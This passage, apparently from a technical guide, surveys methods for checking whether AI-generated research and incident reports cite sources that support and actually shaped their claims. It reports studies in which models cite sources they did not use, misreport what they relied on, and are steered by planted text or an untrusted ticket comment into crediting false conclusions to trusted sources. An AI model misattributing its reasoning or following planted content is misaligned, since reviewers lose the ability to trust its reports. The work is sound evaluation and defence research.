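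The last step is to decide whether the passage supports the claim. A person can do this, but it is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. Gao and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters. If the model returns a probability, the evaluator has to choose a threshold. Long sources may need to be split. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) compares each claim with one window of the source at a time and keeps the highest score, so a claim can fail if its support is split between windows.

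The third option is to give a general language model the claim, the passage and instructions for judging support. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, instructs the judge to split the claim into factual propositions, check each against the supplied sources, and use no outside knowledge. The judge is also told to ignore the source's authority, so a forged document can get full marks for support.

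### Citation precision and recall

Two shares summarise the results:

citation precision = (citations that support their claims) / (all citations)

citation recall = (claims that their citations fully support) / (all claims)

Some claims need two sources together, so these definitions need more detail. Gao and colleagues provide it. Let φ(text, claim) be 1 if the text entails the claim and 0 if it doesn't. For a claim s with a set of citations C:

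- recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1, and otherwise 0
- a citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages in C joined together, s) = 1
- precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, and otherwise 0

An example from Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, shows how this works. A user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If the answer names the country's capital and gives that date, the scores depend on what it cites:

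| Documents cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2/2 |
| Both, and an unrelated one | 1 | 2/3 |
| Only the one about the coup | 0 | 0/1 |
| The one about the coup and an unrelated one | 0 | 0/2 |

A judge that compared the claim with each document separately would fail both citations in the first row, even though the two documents together support the claim. The strict rule also has a drawback, because it gives the document about the coup no credit when it is cited alone, and many readers already know that Kinshasa is the capital.

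When people graded early AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), citation recall was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. Average precision across the engines was 74.5%. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, take the harmonic mean of recall and precision. They also distinguish over-citation, where some citations are redundant, from improper citation, where the citations don't support the statement. The distinction is useful because an editor can delete a redundant citation without changing the claim.

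Neither share measures the quality of an analysis. Gao and colleagues answered each question by copying the top search result and citing it, and got almost perfect citation scores. An incident report made of pasted log lines would score equally well, even though it contains no analysis.

Low citation recall doesn't show that the claims are false. In one test, ChatGPT answered from memory, and software then attached the closest passage to each statement. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, and citation recall was 26.7%. When ChatGPT read the passages first, its answers contained 40.4% of the expected facts, only slightly more, but citation recall was 73.6%.

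### Combining support with trust

To calculate both shares for the sign-in report, suppose that E4, E5 and P each contain what the report cites them for. For example, the report states that a ticket comment calls the event an approved test, and E5 does include that description. E9 doesn't exist, so it can't support the claim it's cited for.

| | Supports its claim | Doesn't support its claim |
|---|---|---|
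| Trusted evidence | 4 | 2 |
| Anything else | 3 | 1 |

Citation precision is 7/10, or 0.70, and G is 0.60. Multiplying them gives 0.42, which is close to the true joint share of 0.40 only by luck. The joint share could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60, depending on whether the same citations fail both checks. The evaluator therefore has to combine the checks one citation at a time.

Citation recall is 7/12, or 0.58, because two of the 12 claims have no citation. Trusted evidence supports only four of the 12, or 0.33. The previous section gave 0.42 because it treated the citation to E3 as sound.

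### Fourteen models as research agents

Onweller and colleagues ran the check on a large scale in May 2026. Each of 14 models searched the web and wrote cited reports. The software then checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table shows seven of the 11 proprietary models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
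|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11, links worked more than 94% of the time and pages were relevant more than 80% of the time, but support ranged from 39% to 77%. Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures support, because a true claim scores zero if the cited page doesn't contain it. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

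Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points above Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The results may not hold for later models.

The size of the test is also unclear. The paper describes 130 questions, but some of its success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but would be possible with 30. The main results may therefore cover fewer reports than the description suggests.

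Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of about 42%, meaning percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6). Links kept working and pages stayed relevant at least 92% of the time at every depth. They suggest that the models found good pages but mixed up the facts as the number of pages grew.

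That explanation is plausible, but the scoring method may have produced some of the drop. Their parser assigns a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge compares each claim with one source at a time, so a claim that needs two sources fails against both. Both rules could lower the scores of longer reports that combine more sources. Onweller and colleagues don't say how long the reports were at each depth, which would help to test this.

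When checking relevance, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which is often enough to identify the topic. The paper doesn't specify whether the same limit applied to the check on facts, although its pseudocode passes the same page content to both checks. If the limit did apply, any fact further down a page would have counted as unsupported, and the true support rates would be higher than reported.

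### Real sources used wrongly

A single verdict of "unsupported" doesn't tell the writer what to fix. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, separate three possible faults in Chinese legal research reports. Existence asks whether the cited law or case is real. Fidelity asks whether the report describes it correctly, and applicability asks whether it supports the point at hand. Each citation gets a score between 0 and 1 on each question, and its overall score is the product:

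citation trust = existence × fidelity × applicability

A real law scores 0.5 for existence if it has expired. Leaving out a key condition halves the fidelity score, and stretching the source to a stronger conclusion halves the applicability score. A citation with only the last two faults would score 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the sign-in report, E3 fails on fidelity because the report misdescribes the record. The verdict's citation fails on applicability because even an accurate description of the log would not provide evidence of an approval.

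Li and colleagues gave seven systems the same 72 research tasks, each with a list of subtopics to cover. They also scored how much of the task each report covered and how much legal authority it supplied, whether or not the report used that authority correctly. These are four of the seven:

| System | Task covered | Legal authority supplied | Citation trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
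| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Deli_DR | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Qwen_DR | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Farui, a commercial legal assistant, got the best trust score by writing thin reports that cited almost nothing. The scoring rule makes this easier by giving a trust score of 1 to any report with no citations.

Systems that cited more generally had lower trust scores. Across nine set-ups, excluding Farui, the rank correlation between the number of references and trust was −0.92. This is weaker evidence than nine independent systems would give, because four of the set-ups used the same model with different search tools. Comparing those four is more direct. When the model was given a search tool for court cases as well as one for laws, it made 146 case citations across all 72 reports, compared with four when it had no tools. Its authority score rose from 0.32 to 0.49, while trust fell slightly,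 from 0.77 to 0.74.

Li and colleagues then had a model revise those reports. Telling it only which citations didn't exist raised trust from 0.74 to 0.81, while telling it about all three kinds of fault raised trust to 0.89. The revised reports supplied less authority (0.42 instead of 0.49), so some of the improvement probably came from removing weak citations.

### Finding the step that introduces the error

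Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can go missing at any handover. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* checks each agent's sentences against what that agent received, and sorts the errors into four types:

- hallucination, where nothing in the agent's input fully supports the sentence
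- reliance on uncited input, where the support comes from material that had no citation
- uncited output, where the input had citations but the agent dropped them
- insufficient citations, where the agent kept only some of the citations that the sentence needs

The method then works backwards from an unsupported sentence in the final report, first testing the agent that wrote it. If that agent used its input correctly, the method tests the agent that supplied the input.

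In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of three open-source systems in the study, this procedure traced 84.7% of the final report's errors to the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Yet the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher. The tracing rule may partly explain why most of the report's errors were still traced to the orchestrator. Tracing stops at the first faulty agent, so an orchestrator error hides any earlier error behind the same sentence.

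The researcher's notes were unreliable, but passages that the searcher had copied from single documents had a mistake rate of only 3.8%. One repair was therefore to give the orchestrator these passages instead of the notes. Another was to add an instruction not to use uncited information.

| AI-Q version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Copied passages instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
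| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The standard errors for recall are between three and four points, so the gains of about five points are uncertain. Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality of the reports, and both are easy enough to try anyway.

The errors differ between systems. In TrajectoryKit, which runs entirely on a small model, 95% of errors in the final reports were hallucinations, and citation recall was 7.1%. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. Better citation handling would prevent few of the errors in a system like this.

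### Correct answers with incomplete citations

A model can find the right answer and still not cite everything a reader needs to verify it. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure, and separate it from cases where the answer is wrong and no citation could support it. They gave 18 models questions that each came with about 20 documents. They already knew the correct answers and which documents were needed to reach them, so they could score the citations without a judge.

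GPT-5.2, the strongest model overall, cited all the necessary evidence when a correct answer depended on one document. On two sets of questions that required combining documents, it cited 87.0% and 93.8% of the necessary documents, counting only correct answers. Llama-3.3-70B cited 49.1% and 61.4% by the same measure.

Most models cited too few documents on these harder questions. They usually cited the document that contained the answer, but were more likely to leave out those earlier in the chain of reasoning, such as the one identifying Kinshasa as the capital. The same could easily happen in an incident report. Suppose a log records a device number, and the inventory lists that device as the finance director's. The sentence "someone signed in on the finance director's laptop" needs citations to both, but a model may cite only the log. Adding the missing citation fixes the sentence, whereas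 deleting the sentence because it failed the check would remove a correct finding.

### Support multiplied by coverage

Chaganti uses a combined measure called trustworthy coverage:

trustworthy coverage = (cited claims that their sources support / all cited claims) × (necessary sources that the report cites / all necessary sources)

Chaganti calls the second factor citation recall, but it counts sources from a reference list rather than supported claims. A small, four-billion-parameter model had to write a cited brief on the topic of each of 63 real papers, and the sources each paper had cited made up the list of necessary sources. The model received those sources directly in half of the runs and had to use search results in the rest.

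| Sources | Characters shown per source | Claims supported | Necessary sources cited | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Supplied | 400 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Supplied | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Showing the model more of each source made its citations much better supported, but didn't help it cite more of the right sources. Search had found only 43% of them, and the model cited nearly all of those. Chaganti concludes that how much of each source the model sees determines support, while search determines trustworthy coverage. The second claim is too strong, because trustworthy coverage is calculated by multiplying support by another factor. Better support therefore raised it too, by about a quarter with searched sources and nearly half with supplied ones.

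The second factor, the share of necessary sources cited, shows when an improvement comes only from deleting claims. In a separate test with shorter briefs, a filter removed claims that their sources didn't support. The supported share rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but the share of necessary sources cited fell from 0.39 to 0.27, and trustworthy coverage barely changed (0.17 to 0.18). Most analyses have no list of necessary sources, and even here the list reflects one group of authors' citing habits.

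### How often the judge is wrong

Every support score depends on the judge, so evaluators compare judges with people. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two judges who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance.

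| Study | What was compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Entailment model and people, citation recall | 85.1% | 0.70 |
| Gao and colleagues | Entailment model and people, citation precision | 77.6% | 0.53 |
| *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | Language model and people, type of error | 76% | 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues | Language model and a legal expert, fidelity to laws | 87.6% | 0.84 |
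| Li and colleagues | Language model and a legal expert, applicability of laws | 86.3% | 0.80 |
| Chaganti | Two automatic judges, support | 74.9% | 0.50 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the judges from the table. Gao and colleagues' entailment model did worse on precision partly because, unlike the human graders, it had no category for partial support. Chaganti's figure doesn't involve people, so it shows only that at least one of the two judges was often wrong.

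The high figures from Li and colleagues also need careful interpretation. On fidelity, the language model agreed with the main expert more often (87.6%) than a second expert did (79.6%). But the main expert had led the work on the scoring rules that the model applied, and the second expert was less involved, so the result may show how well the model learned one person's rules.

A judge with a good overall score can still make important errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight language models as judges on a deliberately hard set, in which only 18.4% of citations supported their claims. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 score of 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of citations the judge passed that were good) and recall (the share of good citations that it passed). The lowest score was 0.65, and the margins of error overlapped,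 so the test doesn't show that an expensive judge is better.

A judge with precision and recall of 0.75 has an F1 of 0.75. If 184 of 1,000 citations support their claims, the judge passes 138 of them, along with 46 that don't. It judges 91% of all citations correctly, but a quarter of those it passes are bad. Its overall support rate is still exactly right, because it wrongly rejects as many citations as it wrongly passes.

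The errors wouldn't cancel for a better research agent. If 600 of 1,000 citations were good, the same judge would pass 450 of them and about 23 of the 400 bad ones, for a support rate of 47% instead of 60%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the share of good citations the judge passes (0.75) and b is the share of bad ones it passes (0.056). Both can change with the type of document, so the evaluator should estimate them from a hand-labelled sample of the same kind of analysis. Onweller and colleagues had people review 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions but published no error rates, so readers can't correct their figures this way.

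An entailment model's threshold has a similar effect. In Chaganti's study, the supported share for briefs based on searched sources, with 1,500 characters shown, fell from 0.67 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.49 at a threshold of 0.7. The main comparisons held at every threshold in that range, so a fixed threshold can be good enough for comparing two versions of a system even when the absolute share means little.

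Using the same judge to improve a system and to score it can also inflate the score. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one set of questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the score from human graders by only 4.6, because some of the selected answers had scored well only through the judge's mistakes. The scores of Li and colleagues' revised reports may be inflated in the same way, since the feedback and the final scores apparently came from the same checks. Chaganti reduced this risk by using one model to repair the briefs and a model from a different family to score them.

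## Testing whether the cited source shaped the answer

The sign-in report cites the sign-in log (E1) for its verdict, "approved test activity". Suppose someone reruns the assistant without E1 and gets the same verdict. They then restore E1, remove the ticket comment (E5), and get "suspicious sign-in" instead. The verdict therefore depended on E5, although the report cites the company's own log. A support check can show that E1 doesn't justify the verdict, but it can't show which source the verdict came from.

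The same mismatch can go unnoticed when the citation supports the claim. Suppose the assistant writes "the sign-in used the correct password" because of a ticket comment, but cites a log that happens to confirm it. The reader isn't misled this time, but in the next case the comment may be false and the assistant may still cite the log as support.

### Answers from memory

A claim in a cited answer can come from the model's training instead of the source. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often this happens by altering the sources. The researchers chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on its training.

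Across six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result came from memory. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims that came from the passages.

An entailment check couldn't distinguish the two kinds of claim. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory cites a source that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect the check to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the original year. The check should have flagged a contradiction and apparently missed the changed date.

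The measured rate also depends on how believable the edit is. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The test therefore partly measures whether the model accepts the altered text. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false year but also gave the true one and flagged an apparent error in the source.

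### The deletion test

Removing a source avoids the need to invent a believable alternative. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model with all the sources and record the answer.
2. Remove one source, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.
3. Compare the two answers.
4. Put the source back and repeat the test for the next one.

For a verdict, the comparison can be as simple as checking whether the label changed. But a model may change its answer between runs for unrelated reasons. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) account for this by rerunning the model four times without each piece of information. When the original answer agrees with that piece, they call the piece influential if at most one rerun gives the same answer, and non-influential if at least three do. If two do, they leave the case unscored.

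Suppose, for example, a source has no effect and the model gives the same verdict 90% of the time. A single rerun would wrongly make the source look influential 10% of the time, while the rule with four reruns would do so about 0.4% of the time. The repeats help only if the model's random variation is switched on.

Asking the model what it relied on gives unreliable answers, though it would take less work. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading models questions that included a user's suggested answer and asked them to end by naming any information they had relied on. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

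Training four smaller open models on the results of deletion tests raised their balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. This measure gives equal weight to influential and non-influential suggestions, and chance is 0.50. The improvement was smaller for prompts with two conflicting pieces of information. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. Zhou and colleagues still consider rerunning the model without each piece the reference standard.

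van Dort and Heuss object that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model genuinely used a document, which in their view requires examining its internal signals. This is a fair limit on what a deletion test proves about the model's inner workings. But someone reviewing the sign-in report mainly needs to know whether the verdict would have been different without E5, and a deletion test answers that directly.

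### The causal citation gap

If the software can read the model's probabilities, it can detect a source's influence even when the answer stays the same. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, compares the probabilities with and without each source using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a verdict with several possible values, it is:

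influence of a source = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a verdict with all the sources, q is its probability without the source being tested, and Σ means the sum over all possible verdicts. For longer answers, Guo adds up the divergence at each position in the text and ignores the citation markers, so the result reflects the answer's content.

The causal citation gap compares the cited source with the most influential one:

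causal citation gap = largest influence of any source − influence of the cited source

Suppose the sign-in assistant can choose only between "approved test" and "suspicious". With all the sources, it gives "approved test" a probability of 0.90. Removing each item in turn gives these invented but plausible results:

| Item removed | Probability of "approved test" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| E1 (sign-in log) | 0.88 | 0.002 |
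| E2 (security alert) | 0.95 | 0.021 |
| E3 (inventory record) | 0.85 | 0.011 |
| E4 (browser string) | 0.89 | 0.001 |
| E5 (ticket comment) | 0.05 | 2.376 |

The verdict cites E1, so the gap is 2.376 − 0.002 = 2.374. If it cited E5, the gap would be zero. That citation would correctly identify where the verdict came from, although E5 would still be untrusted.

The KL divergence doesn't show whether a piece of evidence supported or opposed the verdict. E2 has slightly more influence than E3, but removing E2 made the verdict, "approved test", more likely. A reviewer who wants to know what produced the verdict can instead measure how much the verdict's log probability falls when each piece of evidence is removed. This log probability falls by 2.89 without E5 and rises by 0.05 without E2.

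A gap of zero can also be misleading. If the model answered from memory, removing any source would barely change the answer, so every influence would be close to zero, and so would the gap. The cited source would appear to have shaped the answer even though no source did. The largest influence should therefore be reported alongside the gap.

### Using the gap to catch misleading citations

Guo developed the measure because planted content can lead a model to credit a wrong answer to a trusted source. Guo's support checker rejected most of these citations, but it also rejected 59% of legitimate ones, mainly in sentences that named a source without making a factual claim.

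The alternative was to flag an answer if its causal citation gap exceeded a threshold based on ordinary answers, then remove the most influential source and generate the answer again. Each question came with three sources, so the test needed four runs. Guo tried it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 100 questions in each condition:

| | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers crediting the trusted source, before | 0.13 | 0.13 |
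| After the deletion test | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| False alarms among answers with citations | 6.4% | 15.2% |

The reductions are encouraging but rest on few cases, since a rate of 0.13 represents only 13 answers. In the harder condition, the remaining rate was 0.12 instead of 0.07 when the content was written with the test in mind.

The test transferred poorly to models that cite heavily. For Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, the gap was often large even in ordinary answers. A threshold high enough to accept those answers caught none of the bad citations, while a threshold of zero raised false alarms on 28% to 45% of answers with citations. Guo concludes that these models' ordinary citations often don't point to the source that shaped the answer. This is plausible, but the measure sums differences across the whole answer, so longer answers may also have widened the gaps.

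A gap of zero didn't guarantee a good citation. In seven of the 13 bad answers in the harder condition, the most influential source was the trusted one that the answer cited, even though that source contained no evidence for the answer. The planted source was the most influential in only five.

### Duplicate sources and joint sources

If a chat message repeats the claim in E5, removing either one leaves the other, so the verdict stays the same in both reruns and both items appear to have no influence. Testing each source alone avoids this problem but fails when an answer needs two sources together. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

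| | Removing one source | Showing one source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | Neither looks influential | Both look influential |
| The answer needs both | Both look influential | Neither looks influential |

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives two sources equal credit both when either one is enough to produce the answer and when the answer needs both. It is computed by adding the sources one at a time, recording how much each raises the probability of the answer, and averaging the results over every possible order. The source added first gets the credit if either is enough, and the source added second gets it if both are needed. Each source comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

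The causal citation gap is also less useful when an answer depends on several sources jointly. If the answer needs two equally influential sources and cites only one, the gap is zero and the missing citation goes unnoticed. If one source matters slightly more and the answer cites the other, the gap is positive even though the cited source was necessary.

If a model already knows a fact, deleting the passage it read may change the answer very little, because its memory acts like a duplicate source that can't be removed. Abbas and colleagues tried to use deletion to tell which claims came from memory and which came from the passages. Given a random claim of each kind, their test ranked the two correctly 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%.

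### Tracing an answer through a long context

The number of possible orders grows so quickly that exact Shapley values are impractical for more than a few sources. Software can estimate them from a random sample of orders, but this is still slow for hundreds of passages. TracLLM speeds up the search by testing groups of passages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it would first divide them into eight groups of 25 and estimate each group's influence. It would then keep the five most influential groups, split each in half, and repeat until each group contained one passage, which takes about six rounds.

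TracLLM averages only about the largest fifth of each source's estimated contributions, because a source that matters only in combination with another will seem useless in many of the sampled orders. It can also combine several methods by taking the highest score that any of them gives a passage.

Wang and colleagues tested it by planting misleading text among genuine passages, so they knew what each method should find. The table shows each method's average time per answer and its precision, the share of the passages it picked that contained planted text. MuSiQue contains long documents, and NQ contains questions with 50 retrieved texts each. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

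| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue time | NQ precision | NQ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2.2 s | 0.74 | 0.9 s |
| Remove each passage in turn | 0.17 | 192.1 s | 0.24 | 32.5 s |
| Show each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 s | 0.87 | 1.8 s |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 s | 0.82 | 152.2 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 s | 0.89 | 144.2 s |

The simple deletion test did badly because each question had several planted texts, and any one of them could generally produce the wrong answer. This is an extreme case of the duplicate problem, and it is a serious weakness for security work because an attacker can easily repeat a claim.

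The results support TracLLM itself less strongly. Showing each passage alone was about as accurate on all six datasets and at least 80 times faster on the two in the table. TracLLM should help most when an answer needs several passages together, but these tests contained few such cases. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds all the responsible passages if any one of them is enough or if all are necessary, provided it is allowed to return enough passages. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as an answer that needs E5 and either E1 or E2.

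For the sign-in report, a first test that needs fewer reruns would be to remove all the untrusted items at once. If the verdict changes, at least one of them mattered, and duplicates among them can't hide the effect. This takes one rerun, or four under the rule from Zhou and colleagues. The reviewer could then test the items individually to find which mattered.

### Separating citation from influence

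Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that scores whether an answer is correct, whether it cites the right documents, and whether each document influenced it. The last two scores give every document one of four labels:

| | Removing it changes the output a lot | Removing it changes the output little |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

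"Hallucinated citation" is a harsh name, because the cited document exists and may support the claim. For the sign-in verdict, E1 would get this label, and E5 would be labeled "uncited influential".

The system used a small Qwen model and ten retrieved passages per question. It correctly answered 53.53% of 7,405 questions that each required combining information from multiple documents. Citation fidelity, which compares the cited titles with the benchmark's list of necessary documents, averaged 71.55%. Even if every correct answer had perfect citations, fidelity for the wrong answers must have averaged about 39% or more, so the model often cited useful documents and still failed. Some answers may have been marked wrong only because of their wording, since the scoring compared text.

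Faizan and Alharthi turned off the deletion test for the full run because it needs about 11 model runs per question, or more than 81,000 in total. Their evidence about influence comes from one worked example, a question about whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two documents on the benchmark's list. The deletion test labelled one of these "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". It also labelled seven uncited documents influential and one low-influence.

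This example is less striking than it looks. The software couldn't read the model's probabilities, so it scored influence by how much the answer's words and the set of citations changed:

influence = 0.8 × change in words + 0.2 × change in citations

The score runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.97 over the ten documents, so even the lowest score must have been at least about 0.65. The threshold was at least the median of the ten scores, so "little" influence meant little compared with the other documents. Removing almost any document apparently produced a very different text, which suggests that the score reflected rewording as well as changes in substance. A reviewer who uses a score like this should compare the verdicts or individual claims instead of the whole text.

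### Changing only the stated source

Deleting E5 can show that it shaped the verdict, but not whether the assistant considered where E5 came from. Testing that requires keeping the comment's wording and changing only its stated source. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) applies this test to 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, such as exchanging an item in a customer's order.

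The researchers added one statement to each task and labelled it either a trusted current record or untrusted external text. The statement either supported the correct action or competed with it. The prompt also contained a policy on which sources could determine the action. They then compared the chosen tool and two of its settings under the two labels.

Across five open models, the label changed 5.4% of these choices when the statement competed with the correct action and 1.7% when the statement supported the correct action. When the label changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of the competing cases went from wrong to correct and 1.2% went from correct to wrong. The models therefore usually responded in the right direction, but the size of the effect varied widely between them. The table shows the results for competing statements.

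| Model | Errors with no added statement | Errors with "trusted" label | Errors with "untrusted" label | Choices changed by the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

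In the last column, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B both rarely changed their choices, but for different reasons. The competing statements hardly affected Qwen3-4B under either label. They roughly tripled Qwen3-30B's errors under both labels, so their stated source had little effect on its choices. Llama-3.3-70B changed its choice more often and did not follow most of the untrusted statements. Some of the errors under the "trusted" label may be reasonable, since an agent has some grounds to follow a trusted record that contradicts the rest of the file.

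Including the policy in the prompt reduced errors from 14.9% to 9.5% when the competing statement was untrusted, and from 15.9% to 12.2% when it was trusted. The share of choices that depended on the label barely changed. The policy seems to have made the models more accurate in general without making them much better at distinguishing sources.

Liao and colleagues also removed evidence. In one task, the user authorised two bags, but an old saved preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two with all the evidence, four without the user's authorisation, and two again when the old preference was also removed. The same pattern occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models. In the baggage case, a deletion test on the complete file would probably have found that the old preference had no influence, because the valid evidence masked it. Likewise, a finding that E5 had no influence would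 apply only to the evidence that was present, and the comment might decide the verdict if the log were missing.

These percentages come from tasks that deliberately mixed valid and invalid evidence, so they don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. The stated source was also only a line of text in the prompt, so a model that responds to the words "untrusted external" might still miss the difference between a server log and a ticket comment when the prompt doesn't label them.

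## Checking that the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion

The sign-in report cites the security alert, E2, in two sentences, and both describe the alert correctly. Suppose the alert records that, minutes after the sign-in, the computer connected to a server that a criminal group uses. That is strong evidence against the verdict, "approved test activity". A support check passes both sentences about E2, but it misses the conflict between E2 and the verdict because it compares the verdict only with E1, the item cited there.

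Here the check at least rejects the verdict's citation, but a better-written report could pass every check on its sentences and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### How supported sentences can lead to a wrong conclusion

Suppose an editor adds the company's test calendar to the file and rewrites the report. The new version has three factual sentences: the sign-in used the correct password, it came from the city where the account's owner lives, and the calendar lists a security test for that week. From these, the editor concludes that the sign-in was part of the test. Trusted evidence supports each of the three sentences, so G and citation precision are both 1. The conclusion is an inference and has no citation to check.

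The new report leaves out E2, a milder form of the omissions that Pandey and Bhujang found in summaries of attacks. It also skips a step, since nothing connects this sign-in to the test in the calendar.

The three facts are weak evidence even together. Suppose each is twice as likely if the sign-in was a test as if it was an attack. If they are independent, they favour a test by 2 × 2 × 2, or eight to one. But an attacker who controls the owner's laptop gets both the saved password and the home connection, so the second fact adds little to the first, and the true figure may be closer to four to one. E2 could outweigh all three facts. If such an alert is 50 times as likely in an attack as in a test, the evidence as a whole favours an attack by about six to one, even using the eight-to-one figure.

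Real systems make these mistakes. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,846 flawed explanations of software vulnerabilities into 12 kinds of error. One of the most common was building an argument from supporting evidence while ignoring facts in the code that refuted it. Others included contradictory statements, false assumptions and elaborate attack scenarios based on weak clues.

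### Working backwards from the conclusion

A reviewer can look for these faults by starting at the conclusion:

1. List the premises that must be true for the conclusion to follow.
2. Match each premise to evidence that is trustworthy for that premise.
3. Search the whole file, including items the report never cites, for evidence against the conclusion.
4. Write down the most plausible rival conclusion and ask whether it fits the evidence as well.

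For the original sign-in report, the first three steps give this result:

| Premise of "approved test activity" | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
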